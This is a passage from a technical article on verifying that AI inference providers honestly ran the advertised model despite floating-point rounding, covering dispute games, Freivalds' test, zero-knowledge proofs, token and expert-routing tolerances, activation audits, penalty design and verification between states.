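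In the exact game, a user has to trust only that one party is honest, because the referee can check the last step itself. A TAO committee decides by vote, so its verdict is right only if most of its members are honest. A client who hires several companies and takes the majority answer also relies on an honest majority, but the committee has to run only one operator instead of the whole model.

Random selection helps only if the committee is large enough. If a quarter of the potential members are dishonest, a committee of 7 has a dishonest majority about 7% of the time, and a committee of 25 has one about 0.3% of the time. These figures assume that the dishonest members can't influence the selection.

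A dishonest committee majority can harm an honest provider more than it can help a cheating one. If a provider's output lies outside the theoretical bound, an honest challenger can demand a proof and avoid the committee. An honest provider cannot avoid the committee, because a dishonest challenger can always choose the vote, and the committee can then convict the provider even though its output lies well within the theoretical bound.

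The payments don't ensure honest votes either. In TAO's random audits, committee members receive a fee if they clear the provider and a share of its deposit if they convict. Both exceed the cost of running the operator, but neither depends on whether the vote was right. A member could save money by voting without running the operator, and would earn more by convicting if the share were larger than the fee. For disputes, *TAO* describes a fixed payment regardless of the verdict, which removes the incentive to convict but still lets members save money by not running the operator.

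### Recomputing all or part of the operator

Other checks avoid the committee. The table compares them for the query projection with a 1,000-token prompt.

| Check | What it can detect | Work for the referee |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the operator | Any output number outside its bound, or a tensor outside the percentile thresholds | 34 billion scalar operations |
| Recompute one output number | That number outside its bound | About 12,000 scalar operations |
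| Search down to one scalar operation | Any departure from the agreed order | One scalar operation |
| Freivalds' random test | Large errors, or smaller ones spread over many numbers | About 50 million scalar operations per repetition |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Any violation of the proved statement | Checking a short proof |

A client who acts as referee can run the operator in 64 bits and apply whichever tolerance it prefers. Arun and colleagues note that even the largest operator in most transformers breaks down into matrix-vector products that each need only dozens of megabytes, so memory is not a serious obstacle. Nobody has to trust a committee, but a third party would have to trust the client's verdict or repeat the work.

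The theoretical bound applies to each output number separately, so one number outside it is enough to reject the output. The challenger could point to that number, as in Truebit's matrix game. The referee would then open the 4,096 inputs and 4,096 weights used to compute it, and calculate the sum of their products and the sum of the products' absolute values. This requires 33 kB of data, which even a smart contract might be able to handle. The percentile thresholds don't allow this shortcut, because a percentile depends on the whole tensor.

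On hardware without tensor cores, the parties could also continue the search down to single additions, in an order the provider has committed to. This test is stricter than any bound because it accepts only the output which that order produces. But the provider must commit to the order before it sees the data, or it could try many orders and pick the output it prefers.

### Freivalds' random test

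Checking a matrix product can take much less work than computing it. To test whether *A* × *B* = *C*, Freivalds' algorithm from 1977 draws a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which requires only matrix-vector products. If *r* consists of random zeros and ones, the test misses a wrong product at most half the time, so 20 repetitions reduce the risk to about one in a million.

*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (Ji, Mascagni and Li, 2017) gives an example of why the vector must be random. The correct product has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 6), but a memory fault swaps the two columns. The sum of each row and each column stays the same, so Freivalds' test misses the fault with *r* = (1, 1), which adds up each row. With *r* = (1, 0), the correct product gives (5, 7) and the faulty one gives (6, 6), so the test detects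 the fault.

In a dispute, the referee must draw *r* after the provider has committed to its output, or the provider could choose an error that *r* doesn't reveal. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) adds that a commitment to the weights isn't enough for this test, because the referee needs the weights themselves or some proof of how they act on *r*.

For the query projection, one repetition of the check takes nearly 700 times fewer scalar operations than the multiplication. The saving disappears when the model generates one token for a single request, because the operator is then a matrix-vector product, and *Maverick* (2026) points out that checking such a product takes as much work as computing it. The check also saves less time on real GPUs than the operation count suggests, because its narrow products leave much of the GPU idle. In *Kernel Contracts*, ten repetitions in 32-bit arithmetic on 4,096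 × 4,096 matrices took 8.1% as long as the multiplication on an H100, although they need only 0.7% as many operations.

With rounding, the two sides almost never match exactly, so the test needs a tolerance ε. Ji and colleagues draw the entries of *r* from a normal distribution. They show that the chance of missing an error is at most

2Φ(ε/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the square root of the sum of squared errors in the worst row. The chance is at most 68% if σ equals the tolerance, 8% if σ is ten times as large, and 0.8% if it is a hundred times as large. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) applies this test to attention results from a GPU, with a tolerance calibrated on honest runs.

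Freivalds' test combines all the errors in a row, so it detects widespread errors much better than isolated ones. Suppose honest rounding shifts each of the 4,096 numbers in an output row by about η. With random weights, these shifts combine to about 64η, so a tolerance that rarely rejects honest results might be 256η. A provider that swaps in model weights that are cheaper to run might shift every number by 40η. The combined error would be about 2,560η, and the test would miss it at most 8% of the time. But if the provider changes only one number, by 64η, the output will usually pass even ten repetitions. The test is therefore good at catching model swaps but can't replace checking each number.

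### A cryptographic proof of one operator

A zero-knowledge proof lets a smart contract check the operator without running it or relying on a vote. To prove a matrix multiplication, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) cuts both matrices into short segments, proves a statement about each segment, pairs the proofs, and merges them in a binary tree until one remains. A hash ties the weights to the committed model.

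Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, but the provider has to do it for only one operator. At the 10,000-fold overhead that Arun and colleagues cite, proving the query projection would take as much computation as about 25 forward passes of the example model. That might be acceptable for a rare dispute, but not for every request.

These proof systems work with exact integers, so every floating-point rounding adds to the statement the provider must prove. *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) uses the sum-check protocol to prove a matrix product followed by a single rounding step. In this protocol, a verifier checks a claim about a very long sum through a short series of random challenges. TAO's proof has to reproduce a whole 32-bit reference run, with thousands of roundings for each output number. A proof that compared the output with the exact product would need far fewer roundings and would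 also avoid the reference run's own errors.

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) builds a tolerance into the protocol, so that a provider can prove that a sum is approximately right. The risk that the verifier accepts a false claim depends on the ratio of the tolerance to the provider's error. As with the normal-distribution version of Freivalds' test, the verifier is very likely to reject large errors but may accept errors close to the tolerance.

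## What if rounding changes a token or an expert choice?

A tiny rounding difference can make two honest machines pick different tokens, after which their outputs diverge. A dispute game can handle this if the provider commits to its choices as well as its numbers. The challenger then follows the provider's choices instead of making its own, and checks that each was close enough to the best.

A language model picks the token with the highest score or draws one at random from the likely candidates, and in many models a router also picks which parts of the network process each token. Even the smallest change in the scores can switch any of these choices. No finite magnification factor bounds the resulting jump, so no useful tolerance satisfies the condition for comparing complete runs.

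### How a near-tie splits two texts

Suppose a story begins "They crossed the lake in a", and the exact scores of "boat" and "canoe" differ by 10⁻⁶. Two honest runs can differ by up to 10⁻⁵ in any score.

| | Score of "boat" | Score of "canoe" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | 5.000001 | 5.000000 | boat |
| Provider | 5.000003 | 4.999998 | boat |
| Challenger | 4.999996 | 5.000004 | canoe |

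Each machine feeds its own word back into the model, so the next forward passes have different inputs. The numbers that represent "boat" and "canoe" differ by far more than any rounding error. One story may turn into a fishing trip and the other into a ride down rapids. The repeated answers about Richard Feynman diverged in the same way.

Comparing the final texts would therefore accuse an honest provider. A tolerance wide enough to accept both stories would accept almost any story.

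### Checking each token on the provider's own text

To fix this, the provider commits to every token. The challenger runs the model on the prompt followed by the provider's text, so it judges each token given the provider's earlier tokens. If the challenger would have chosen a different token at one position, the text it checks at later positions stays the same. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) use this method in *DiFR* to audit model services. They note that processing a finished text in one pass often has three to five times the throughput of generating it. If the comparison allows a tolerance, this pass doesn't have to match the original run bit for bit.

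Let *D* be the most by which two honest runs can differ in any score. Write *p* and *c* for the provider's and challenger's scores, *t* for the provider's token and *b* for the token that the challenger scores highest. An honest provider chose *t* because *p(t)* ≥ *p(b)*, so

*c(t)* ≥ *p(t)* − *D* ≥ *p(b)* − *D* ≥ *c(b)* − 2*D*.

The challenger should therefore accept any token within 2*D* of its own best. In the example, "boat" trails "canoe" by 8 × 10⁻⁶ and 2*D* is 2 × 10⁻⁵, so "boat" passes.

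If a token fails, the dispute starts at its position. *TAO* outlines an extension to text generation in which the parties first find the earliest faulty generation step, then search the operators within it. The last of these operators chooses the token. If the provider has committed to its scores, the challenger can dispute the choice by naming a token with a higher committed score. The referee then only compares two numbers, which involves no rounding. If the chosen token does have the highest committed score, the fault must be in how the provider computed the scores, and the search continues among the ordinary operators.

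The test lets the provider pick whichever nearly tied token it prefers. If ten two-way near-ties came up in every version of an answer, the provider could choose among 1,024 acceptable texts.

A provider can also make its tokens reproducible before it sends them. *LLM-42* generates text with ordinary fast kernels and periodically replays a fixed window of recent tokens deterministically. If the replay gives a different token, the system rolls back, so users receive only tokens that have passed this check. A challenger that can run the same deterministic replay could compare tokens exactly.

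### Sampling needs a shared seed

Services often draw tokens at random, so an unlikely token may result from cheating or chance. A verifier could check whether the tokens are plausible on average. But when Karvonen and colleagues compressed a model's weights to 4 bits and adjusted its sampling temperature until the average matched the honest model's, the check did little better than guessing.

Fixing the random numbers in advance removes most of this freedom. Many serving programs sample by adding noise to each score and taking the largest total:

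total for token *i* = score of *i* + *T* × *gᵢ*,

where *T* is the temperature and *gᵢ* is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. This draws each token with the probability the model gives it. If both parties generate the noise from the same seed, sampling becomes a choice of the largest total, and the 2*D* test applies as before. Suppose *T* = 1, "boat" scores 5.0 with noise 0.1, and "raft" scores 3.8 with noise 1.9. The totals are 5.1 and 5.7, so every honest machine picks "raft". In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, over 98% of tokens matched exactly.

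The provider must not choose the seed, or it could try many seeds and keep the text it likes best. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) derives the seed from a number the client supplies.

The tolerance also has to suit the sampling method. Some programs divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, as wide as the token's probability, and pick the token whose interval contains a random number. Rounding shifts the boundaries slightly, so if the random number is close to a boundary, rounding can change the choice to a neighbouring token in the vocabulary list. The two tokens' scores may be far apart, so the tolerance has to apply to the distance between the random number and the boundary.

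Filters add another discrete choice. Before sampling, many services discard all but the most likely tokens, and a token near the cutoff may pass the filter on one machine but not on another. In honest runs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.04% to 0.05% of the provider's tokens fell outside the verifier's filter. If a referee treated each one as cheating, it would wrongly convict the provider in about one 500-token answer in five. The provider's filter can also remove a token that the challenger's keeps. If that token has the largest total, the provider's honest choice may trail it by any amount. The challenger should therefore accept tokens just outside its own cutoff and ignore competing tokens barely inside it.

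### Does a tie-break rule settle the matter?

Yao and colleagues propose that the parties agree in advance on a rule for near-ties, such as picking the first token in alphabetical order or using a hash of public data to select one. They write that honest runs will then make the same choice, but this holds only if the parties agree on which tokens are nearly tied.

Suppose tokens within 0.001 of the best count as tied, and the first in alphabetical order wins.

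| | Score of "canoe" | Score of "boat" | Gap | Tied? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 5.000000 | 4.999004 | 0.000996 | Yes | boat |
| Challenger | 5.000003 | 4.998998 | 0.001005 | No | canoe |

The rule prevents disagreements when the gap is near 0 but creates new ones when it is near 0.001. If gaps of both sizes are equally common, honest parties will disagree about as often as before.

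Any other fixed rule has the same problem unless it ignores the scores. If the scores change gradually from a case where the rule picks "canoe" to one where it picks "boat", the choice has to switch somewhere, and two honest runs on opposite sides of that point will disagree. So the challenger still has to accept the provider's committed choice whenever scores within the tolerance could have led to it.

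A rule for breaking exact ties is still useful, because they can occur in low-precision formats. Neighbouring BF16 numbers around 5 are about 0.03 apart, so two candidates can easily get the same score. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) suggests that exact ties may explain some of the changes in expert choice when a router uses BF16.

A tie-break rule also works fully if the scores are bit-exact. Solberg runs the whole model in integer arithmetic, so the model's inputs determine every sampling decision. This made the model less accurate. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, its top token matched the BF16 model's at only 86.3% of positions.

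### Expert routing inside a forward pass

Committing to the text isn't enough for a mixture-of-experts model, which makes further choices inside each forward pass. Many of its layers contain a set of small networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and the layer uses only the few with the highest scores, such as 8 of 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the eighth and ninth experts have almost equal scores, rounding can swap one for the other, and the layer's output changes abruptly.

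*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by generating answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with one program and running the same texts through another. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

To remedy this, they recorded the first program's expert choices and made the second program reuse them, while still computing for itself how much weight to give each chosen expert. This halved the divergence between the two programs' token probabilities, from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 they found for a similar model without experts. Developers already use such records in training. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run that reused the serving program's choices, and *Miles v0.1* (2026)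 has SGLang return its expert choices along with the generated tokens.

A training program can reuse the recorded expert choices without checking them because the same team runs both programs, but a challenger has to check them. Otherwise, a provider could send every token to whichever experts cost it the least to run. The provider therefore commits to the experts chosen for each token and layer. The challenger uses those experts in its own run and checks that no unchosen expert scores more than 2*D* above a chosen one, where *D* is now the tolerance for router scores.

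*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar distance for any choice of the top *K* items, as the smallest total change to the scores that would make the recorded choice correct. Suppose four experts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.500 and 0.499, and the provider recorded the first, second and fourth as its top three. Changing the scores by a total of 0.001 would tie the third and fourth experts, so the distance is 0.001. The provider needs to store only the chosen items, and Guo and colleagues estimate that these records take about 1 kB per token even for the largest open models.

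Once the choices are fixed, the rest of the forward pass is a chain of ordinary operators with finite magnification factors. The search can then treat routing as two operators, scoring and selection. The referee checks the router's scores against a rounding bound, because they come from a small matrix multiplication. It checks the selection exactly, by comparing the committed scores.

Two problems remain. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert can take at once, so other customers' tokens may fill a token's best expert. An honest provider would then fail the check unless it also committed to a record of those limits being reached. Expert choices also give the provider more freedom than tokens alone. Ma and colleagues found that about six routers per token differed between the two programs. If each were an independent near-tie between two experts, the provider would have 64 acceptable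 routes for every token. It could try several and keep one that leads to a token it prefers, although each attempt would take extra computation.

### Audits of tokens and activations

Several recent methods check a provider's work despite rounding, without a dispute game. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, uses the shared seed to measure how far each of the provider's tokens scores below the verifier's top token, then averages this gap over many tokens. They tested it on three models with different GPUs and serving software. The table shows how well it separated honest runs of Qwen3-30B-A3B from three altered ones. Each figure is the chance that a batch of altered tokens scores worse than a batch of honest ones, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

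| Tokens in the batch | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Cached keys and values in 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.528 | 0.511 | 0.501 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

When the provider and verifier used the same GPU type and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

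The single-token results make it hard to settle a dispute over one token in 16-bit arithmetic. In one honest set-up on A100 GPUs, one token in a thousand trailed the verifier's best token by at least 4.0. With 4-bit weights, one in a thousand trailed by at least 3.1. A tolerance wide enough for that honest provider would therefore also accept nearly every token from the 4-bit model.

Activations, the intermediate values a model computes, give more information per token. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses them into a few numbers with a random projection that both parties share. It detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens, and the 8-bit cache from 16 tokens.

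*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) also uses a fingerprint of activations. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer and encodes them with their positions in 258 bytes. It uses large values because rounding changes them relatively little. The verifier recomputes the values, counts how many have different exponents, and compares the mantissas of the rest. In BF16, a fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ.

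| Comparison | Powers of two that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model on different GPUs or with different attention kernels | At most 28 |
| Altered prompt | At least 67 |
| Different model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing honest runs from the same experiments, so the lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it would be on new set-ups. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

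Activation fingerprints don't show how the provider chose the text. A provider could write an answer with a small model, run the advertised model over it once, and submit valid fingerprints. Token-DiFR can detect this because many of the small model's tokens would differ from those the advertised model would produce with the given seed.

Guo and colleagues check token and expert choices together. Their 32-bit reference run follows the provider's recorded choices, and they flag a request if too many of its scores are far from the reference. They caught 42% to 99% of requests answered by a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those run in 8 bits instead of 16. They tested only a few thousand honest requests and flagged none, so their estimate that the method flags fewer than one honest request in 100,000 is an extrapolation.

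### Why these audits do not locate a faulty operator

Tokens and last-layer activations depend on everything the provider did, including the prompt format, weights, arithmetic and, for tokens, sampling, so a bad result doesn't show which of these caused it. When Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services for a Llama model, two scored badly, probably in large part because they used an older prompt template, and their arithmetic may have been correct.

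A verdict based on thousands of tokens applies to the whole batch, so it doesn't identify which token to start searching from. Many tensors can share the same short fingerprint, so a fingerprint doesn't commit the provider to one complete tensor, and the referee would have no fixed input from which to recompute a step.

*VeriLLM* (2025) records the model's internal state at the boundaries between groups of layers. Each verifier recomputes one group from its recorded input and commits to the results with a Merkle root. This can narrow a fault to a group of layers, but finding the faulty operator would require commitments to the tensors inside that group.

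## How often would the check miss a cheat or accuse an honest provider?

In TAO's own tests, no attack got past its measured thresholds and no honest run led to a dispute. But the tests were small, used 32-bit arithmetic and mostly aimed at implausible outputs, so they provide little evidence about subtler changes. Cruder cheating, such as running a smaller model, is easier to detect, and a penalty can deter it if somebody checks often enough. Rival states face a further problem, since a failed check may not show whether anyone cheated.

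### Changes small enough to pass

*TAO* reports simulated attacks by a provider that knew the model, the input and every tolerance. The provider added small errors to the operators' outputs. It used an optimiser to search for errors that would change the model's prediction but stay within every operator's tolerance. It couldn't change the committed weights or graph.

BERT-large classified texts, ResNet-152 classified images, and Qwen3-8B predicted the next token of a web text. For each input, Yao and colleagues ranked the wrong answers by how close their scores were to the winning score. They split the ranking into fifths and randomly picked one answer from each as a target for the attack. The table shows how often the attack made the model predict the target. Each range covers the five groups of targets.

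| Tolerance at each operator | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured percentile thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Square-root bound | 0% | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Worst-case bound | 14.6% to 58.6% | 0% | 6.4% to 12.6% |

The attack succeeds most often on the targets closest to the winner. With the worst-case bound as the only check, it reached 31% of its targets on BERT-large. These results support TAO's decision to let a challenger call for a committee vote when an output falls within the calculated bound.

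The attacks on the percentile thresholds still failed after Yao and colleagues tripled the thresholds. It isn't clear whether this factor of 3 is TAO's existing safety factor or is applied on top of it.

### How much do these tests show?

If an attack on the percentile thresholds succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no success in 1,250 attempts is (1 − *p*)¹²⁵⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds 0.24%. Seeing no successes therefore gives a 95% upper limit of 0.24% on the success rate for each model. But the 1,250 targets came from only 250 inputs, and five attempts on the same input are likely to fail together. Counting each input once raises the limit to 1.2%.

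Yao and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on 1,000 inputs with an honest provider, and none led to a dispute. The same calculation puts the false-alarm rate below 0.30%. At a rate of 0.30%, a service with a million requests a day could still face 3,000 false alarms a day if someone checked every request. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a false alarm.

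Both limits apply only to conditions like those in the tests, which used 32-bit arithmetic, four types of Nvidia GPU and a few standard datasets. The attacks were all of one kind, and a better attack might succeed where these failed.

The choice of targets is a bigger weakness. Qwen3-8B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so even the closest fifth contains about 30,000, most of which make no sense as the next word. Their scores trailed the winner's by about 18 on average. A cheating provider would more likely want a plausible alternative, such as "approve" instead of "reject", which might trail by less than 1.

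Even the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B narrowed the gap by about 0.8 on average, and by more than 2 with the tripled thresholds. Narrowing it by 0.8 makes the target about 2.2 times as probable relative to the winner. If an attack could narrow the runner-up's gap as much, a provider could change the next token whenever the model's first choice was less than about twice as probable as its second. The shift may be smaller for a runner-up, because similar tokens tend to get similar scores, but the tests don't show whether it is.

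A challenger would notice a shift of 0.8, since honest 32-bit runs differ by far less. But it could still lose the dispute, because each operator's deviation would be within that operator's threshold.

Lower precision makes such changes harder to detect. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that the provider record the activations between groups of layers, and that a secure processor later recompute some of the groups. They measured how much a provider would have to alter these activations to change the model's output, and compared this with the differences between honest runs. In BF16 the two were often similar in size, so no threshold could separate cheating from rounding without many false alarms. In 32-bit arithmetic, honest differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and well below the smallest alteration that changed the output.

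Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits for checking inference. They add that a provider would rarely have time to search for a suitable change while the customer waits, but they don't treat this as a guarantee.

### Smaller models and compressed weights

A provider that wants to save money would more likely run a smaller model or compress the weights. TAO's attack tests don't cover either change. Yao and colleagues say only that such changes typically fall far outside the calculated bounds.

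A rough calculation for the query projection, assuming normally distributed weights and inputs, supports them. Compressing the weights to 4 bits would typically shift an output number by about 0.3% of the sum of its products' absolute values, whereas the worst-case bound allows 0.024%. Compressing them to 8 bits would typically shift it by about 0.02%, but roughly a quarter of the 4.1 million output numbers would still exceed the bound, and a single one is enough to fail the check.

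The best measurements come from the token audits by Karvonen and colleagues, which reliably detected 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache given enough tokens. But their evaluation allowed the audits to flag up to 1% of honest batches. That rate is acceptable if a flag only prompts further tests, but far too high if it means the provider loses its deposit.

Widespread cheating is also easier to find by sampling. Jin and colleagues calculate that if a provider tampers with 100 of 1,000 recorded blocks and the client checks 10 at random, the client has about a 65% chance of finding a bad block. If the provider tampers with only one block, the chance is 1%.

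### How large must the penalty be?

*TAO* derives a minimum penalty from these error rates. A provider earns the same fee *R* whether it runs the right model at cost *C* or a cheaper one at cost *C′*. It pays the penalty *S* with probability *d* if it cheats and with probability *f* if it is honest. Its expected profits are

honest: *R* − *C* − *fS*

cheating: *R* − *C′* − *dS*.

Honesty is more profitable if

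*S* > (*C* − *C′*)/(*d* − *f*).

The detection rate *d* is the share of results that someone checks, multiplied by the chance that a check catches a cheat. Suppose challengers and random audits check 5% of results and miss one in a thousand of the cheats they check, as in an example from *TAO*. Then *d* is 0.05 × 0.999, or 4.995%. Suppose also that an honest run costs 1 cent and running a smaller model costs 0.4 cents.

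| False-alarm rate *f* | Minimum penalty | Honest provider's expected loss per request |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 cents | 0 |
| 0.3% | 12.8 cents | 0.04 cents |
| 2% | 20.0 cents | 0.4 cents |
| 4% | 60.3 cents | 2.4 cents |
| 5% | No penalty works | – |

A false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the upper limit from the honest runs, would barely matter. At 4%, an honest provider would lose more than twice its running costs to undeserved penalties, and at 5% it would pay the penalty as often as a cheat.

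This formula applies the false-alarm rate to every result, including the 95% that nobody checks. That is reasonable if a dishonest challenger can dispute any result. If false alarms arise only in the 5% of results that someone checks, a rate of 4% would raise the minimum penalty from 12.0 to just 12.5 cents.

For targeted cheating, *TAO* gives the provider's expected profit as *R* − *C″*, where *C″* is the cost of the attack, including the search for a suitable change. The formula contains neither a detection rate nor a penalty. Yao and colleagues argue that the attack is unprofitable because *C″* is much larger than the fee, but they don't count what the provider might gain from the altered answer. If the search took 300 steps and each cost as much as three honest runs, at one cent per run, it would cost $9. That is far more than a fee of a few cents, but the provider could still profit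 if the answer decides who receives $1,000.

Adding the gain and a penalty to the formula would not solve the problem, because a change within the tolerance passes the check by design. A provider that makes such a change would pay the penalty hardly more often than an honest one, so no affordable penalty would deter it. The only protection is that useful changes that small are hard to find.

### Who will do the checking?

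The example assumes that somebody checks 5% of the results. *TAO* requires that a challenger earn more than its costs when the provider is guilty, but the challenger has to find a guilty provider first. If one result in 100 is false and a check costs 1 cent, the challenger spends about $1 on checks for every cheat it finds. The dispute then costs about as much as 100 simple payments on Ethereum. Real penalties would therefore have to be much larger than those in the table.

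Better deterrence also leaves fewer cheats to find, which gives challengers less reason to look. This is the verifier's dilemma, and Conway and colleagues model it as a game between one provider and one challenger. Running the model costs either of them *C*. A challenger that catches a cheat receives a reward *W*, and one that doesn't check loses *L* if the provider cheats. If the provider cheats with probability *q*, the challenger expects *qW* − *C* from checking and −*qL* from not checking. It has no preference when

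*q* = *C*/(*W* + *L*).

With a cost of 1 cent, a reward of 12 cents and a loss of 8 cents, the challenger does equally well by checking or not checking when the provider cheats 5% of the time. If the provider cheats less often, the challenger stops checking. A larger reward lowers this rate but never to zero.

The provider likewise has no preference between cheating and honesty when the challenger checks with probability (*B* + *C*)/(*B* + *S*), where *B* is the provider's gain from an undetected cheat and *S* is the deposit it loses when caught. For a gain of 10 cents and a deposit of $1, that probability is 10%.

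opML's attention challenge, which makes randomly selected challengers prove that they know the result, gives them a reason to check even if nobody cheats. A challenger that doesn't check risks losing its deposit *G* with the probability *t* that it has to reply. Checking is always worthwhile if *tG* is greater than *C*. In Conway and colleagues' example, *t* is 0.1%, *G* is $1 and *C* is $0.001, so *tG* only equals *C* and the deposit would have to be slightly larger.

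The attention challenge works only with bit-exact results, because a hash of the exact output determines who must reply. An honest challenger with a different type of GPU could stay silent when it should reply, and lose its deposit just like a challenger that hadn't checked.

Random audits can work with tolerances, because the protocol can pay for each check whether or not it finds a fault. Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, have a second server repeat a random share of the jobs. If servers earn *R* per job and lose *S* for cheating, and a fraction *r* of them collude, honesty is the best strategy when this share exceeds

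*C*/((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*)).

The protocol would have to repeat 2.2% of jobs with a cost of 1 cent, a reward of 2 cents, a penalty of 48 cents and 10% of servers colluding. Zhang and Wang assume exact arithmetic, so their formula has no term for false alarms.

*VeriLLM* allows for honest disagreement. If an honest result lies close to the reference with probability 1 − μ, two honest results match with probability at least about (1 − μ)². Most verifiers will then tend to accept an honest provider's result if the share of honest verifiers exceeds 1/(2(1 − μ)²), which is 55% for μ = 5% and 78% for μ = 20%. If μ is above about 29%, even a fully honest group of verifiers is not enough. A provider can pay to dispute a rejection and receives twice its cost if it wins, which makes disputes profitable for an honest provider but not for a dishonest one.

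### When the parties are states

Governments could use similar checks to enforce an agreement on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a verifier rerun a random sample of the inference that a state declares. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes such a system. Devices on a data centre's network hash the traffic, and only the hashes leave the site. The inspecting state later picks some of the hashes at random, and isolated machines inside the data centre rerun the corresponding work. Each side supplies machines that it trusts, and a third party supplies another set.

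If a thousand checks all pass, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.30% of the work breaks the rules, however much work the data centre does. But if one in a thousand checks of honest work fails for technical reasons, a thousand such checks will produce at least one failure 63% of the time.

Cankaya points out that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether a state tried to evade the rules, a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or the checking software wrongly flagged an unusual case. Inspections lose much of their deterrent effect if a state can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and the agreement will soon collapse if the other side treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya proposes that the parties test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on a series of steps that each require more disclosure, but doesn't specify what an investigation would involve.

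With bit-exact replay, a provider cannot blame a mismatch on rounding. Cankaya's earlier work on replay gives two reasons why this matters between states. First, any freedom in the output could carry a hidden message, and tolerances limit that freedom without eliminating it. Second, exact bits can expose undeclared work, because adding a secret request to a batch may change how the other results round.

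A dispute game could also locate the fault, which would narrow down the cause. If the search ended at weights that don't match the declared model, the declaration was false. If every operator that uses a certain kernel gave different results, the record probably lists the wrong software. If a single number was wrong and every later step was computed correctly from it, that would suggest a hardware fault. A state could plant such an error deliberately, but it could not do so often without exceeding the fault rate found in earlier tests.

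The parties would need hashes of the intermediate tensors from the original run to locate a random hardware fault, because a rerun wouldn't reproduce it. Cankaya's system mainly records input and output tokens, and hashes of activations are optional.

The game might also help when the isolated machines' results differ. In Cankaya's design, each side has a simple trusted processor that sends the heavy computation to fast but untrusted hardware, and any mismatch leads to an investigation. The trusted processors could instead search for the first operator on which the fast machines' results differ and check that operator themselves.

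The ordinary game doesn't work with secret weights, because a challenger needs the weights and the input to build its own trace. TAO is therefore meant for open models or for verifiers with authorised access. If countries used the game to check each other, the challenger would have to work inside the data centre and keep its moves there. Each round of a binary search reveals up to one bit about the disputed run, so a 13-round game could reveal up to 13 bits. Cankaya warns that a leak of even fewer than ten bits from the checking machines could be harmful.

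Jin and colleagues protect the weights by recomputing blocks in a secure processor at the provider's site that outputs only the verdict. This may satisfy a company's customers, but Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial chips to withstand attacks by foreign governments or the manufacturer's own government. A zero-knowledge proof would keep the weights secret without a trusted chip, but an exact check would require it to reproduce the GPU's rounding, and how to do that is still an open problem.
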